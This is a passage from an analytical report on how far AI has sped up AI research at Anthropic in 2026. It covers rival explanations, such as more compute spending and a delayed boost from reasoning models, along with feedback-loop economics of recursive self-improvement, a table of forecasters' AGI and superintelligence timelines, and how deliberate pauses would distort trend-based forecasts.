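rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments stays the same, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the labour needed to about ten times as much.

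She points out that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. But her estimate assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, and METR considers the staff poll unreliable, so the agreement between them is poor evidence that AI was the cause.

Evidence from code supports only a much lower minimum. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2 in the second quarter of 2026, assuming that the extra code was as good and as concise as the old. If compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, an uplift of 2 makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast under Cotra's formula. The true uplift may be well above that minimum, especially with Anthropic's newer internal models. If it isn't, something besides AI must explain much of the 1.9.

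### Other explanations for the speed-up

One candidate is compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without using more compute to train its final models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI gives researchers more ideas to test, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. He cites a formula similar to Cotra's, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. In this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. He concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's speed-up.

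Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a related conclusion. They trace much of the speed-up to faster growth in research inputs, especially spending, but do not settle how much of the gain is due to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, cites similar doubts from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They observed that Anthropic's spending on compute appears to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. These people work for Anthropic's rivals, but anyone can check their argument against Anthropic's spending figures if the company publishes them.

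Even if extra spending explains most of the gain, AI may have caused some of that spending by making research more worthwhile. The source of the gain matters for forecasts because a speed-up that needs ever more compute will run into the supply limits, while one from AI labour alone might not.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. Anthropic may have had the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier.

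The public index supports this explanation. If AI had doubled the speed of research everywhere, the frontier should have sped up again, but GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was almost exactly on the line fitted to models since 2024. Unreleased models could still be ahead of that line. The next year should help distinguish between the explanations, because a one-off boost from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic's rate steady or falling, while growing help from AI should push it higher.

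METR's evidence makes a real speed-up at Anthropic likely, but its 80% seems too high as an estimate of what AI labour alone contributed. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute doesn't depend on the redacted evidence, and METR accepts that other causes may have had large effects in 2025.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, because the research produces better AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that the company had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

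A feedback loop can speed up progress without causing runaway growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models recursive self-improvement as a set of loops and shows that the outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 6%, and each 1% of extra research output improves AI by 0.8%. The elasticities are 0.6 and 0.8, and their product is 0.48. The first improvement of 10% leads to a second of 4.8%, then a third of 2.3%, and so on, for a total that approaches 19%. If the product were 1.2, the improvements would grow from 10% to 12% to 14.4%, and progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it.

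In a rough calculation with existing data, Wu estimated that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be strengthening. This is compatible with METR's finding, because weak feedback can still speed up progress. Wu published the calculation in September, before METR's report, so newer data could change the result.

Wu also distinguishes narrow ability at AI research benchmarks from broad ability at economically valuable work. A strong loop in narrow ability could raise AECI scores quickly while making the models only slightly more useful to, say, an architect. METR's figure of 1.9 applies to well-specified tasks, so it does not show that broad ability is improving at the same rate.

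METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI often seem to disagree more than they do, because they predict different events under different conditions.

| Forecast | Event | Timing | Condition |
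|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, May 2026 | Something like AGI, leading to an intelligence explosion | 3–4 years | Current trends continue |
| Todd, May 2026 | The same | 1–2 years | Progress accelerates |
| AI Futures Project's default model, reported by Todd | Takeoff, when AI progress becomes extremely fast | About 2 years | Starts when AI has made overall progress 1.2 times as fast |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | AGI | Median of 3 years | None stated, but its author expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027 |
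| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year | Acceleration compounds as in a naive extrapolation |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but forecasters set different thresholds. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly everything. Cotra's date comes from a naive extrapolation and is not necessarily the date she considers most likely.

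The two-year figure from the AI Futures Project's model depends on the median assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. The group's August 2026 assessment that events were moving at 70 to 90% of AI 2027's pace provides a rough check. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive between May 2028 and March 2029, rather than at the end of 2027 as in the scenario. This is only arithmetic, and it assumes a constant pace even though the scenario's events accelerate.

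More cautious researchers have expected AI to speed up research only slightly. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. METR's plausible range now starts at 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range. His forecast therefore looks too low, unless the critics are right that AI accounts for less than half of the gain.

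Stricter definitions also lead to later forecasts. In AI Digest's survey, half of the forecasters did not expect machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. That includes physical work, where time horizons are far shorter than in software, so someone could reasonably expect automated AI research by 2028 and still be in that half.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies or governments could also slow progress deliberately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If companies adopted OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity, models would stop improving on that measure for a while, even if it were still technically possible to train better ones.

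If development paused for six months and then resumed at the old rate, a forecast based on a 3.6-month doubling time would give a horizon 3.2 times too long on every date after the pause. The forecaster would have been right about how fast development advances the horizon but wrong about the dates. A chip shortage that halted progress for six months would produce the same points on the chart, but it would count against her view of what companies could build, so she needs to know why progress stopped as well as when.

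A pause can stop training, releases or research. If a company keeps training but stops releasing models, public scores level off while internal ones keep rising, and the public trend jumps when releases resume. If training pauses but research continues, scores may also jump afterward, because the company will have better methods ready. Tadepalli's analysis suggests that a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% implies, because even researchers with excellent AI assistants would be limited by how many experiments they could run.

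A forecast based on a trend is more useful for planning if it gives a date that assumes no pause and, separately, the probability of a pause. Suppose a manager expects a capability in mid-2028 but sees a 25% chance that a pause will delay it by a year. The average date is September 2028, but the capability is unlikely to arrive then. She would do better to plan for mid-2028 and check that her plans would still work if it arrived in mid-2029.
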